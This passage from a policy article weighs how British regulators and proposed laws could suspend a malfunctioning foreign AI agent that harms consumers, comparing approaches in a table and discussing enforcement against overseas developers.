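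The FCA could restrict any authorised payment company the agent uses, and banks could block access they reasonably suspect is fraudulent. The CMA could ask a court for an interim order, but it would have to argue that the company was trading unfairly, which is not obvious if the company only made a mistake. AISI could help find the cause if the developer cooperated.

The ICO comes closest to being able to shut an agent down. UK data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain, and in urgent cases the ICO can require a company to comply with an order within 24 hours. An agent barred from processing its customers' personal data could do almost nothing for them. But the ICO would also be using a data protection power to deal with stolen savings and unwanted purchases, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

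| Approach | Who could stop the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | The ICO, the FCA and the CMA, each within its own field | Nobody is responsible for the whole product |
| Ministers' plans | The same regulators, plus ministers for suppliers to critical sectors | Banks and shops are not among the sectors reported |
| Human rights committee | A new AI regulator | The agent might be in a low-risk tier until it fails |
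| Business committee | An authority with power to halt deployment | Parliament must decide who holds the power and when it applies |
| Clement-Jones's amendment | The government | The fault might not count as a national security emergency |

If separate action by the three regulators took ten days and a single order took two, the single order would spare 160,000 people. The business committee's proposals could save more time, because the developer would have to report the incident as soon as it noticed the problem. The human rights committee's proposed regulator might have prevented the release altogether, but only if it had classed the agent as high-risk and its testers had found the weakness.

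All of these orders depend on a foreign company obeying them. Shutting British data centres would not stop a model that runs in Virginia. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company with two million British customers has a good reason to comply, especially if banks and app stores would otherwise cut it off. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, the authorities could stop the company's service but not other people's copies of the model.

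The example supports a short statute more than a comprehensive one. Parliament could require developers that sell in Britain to report serious incidents, and let one authority suspend an agent across every sector while specialist regulators investigate. Developers would have less reason to delay a release than if they needed approval first. The law would do little about models that become dangerous before anyone sells them, so Britain would still need the cooperation that Burnham is seeking through the G20.
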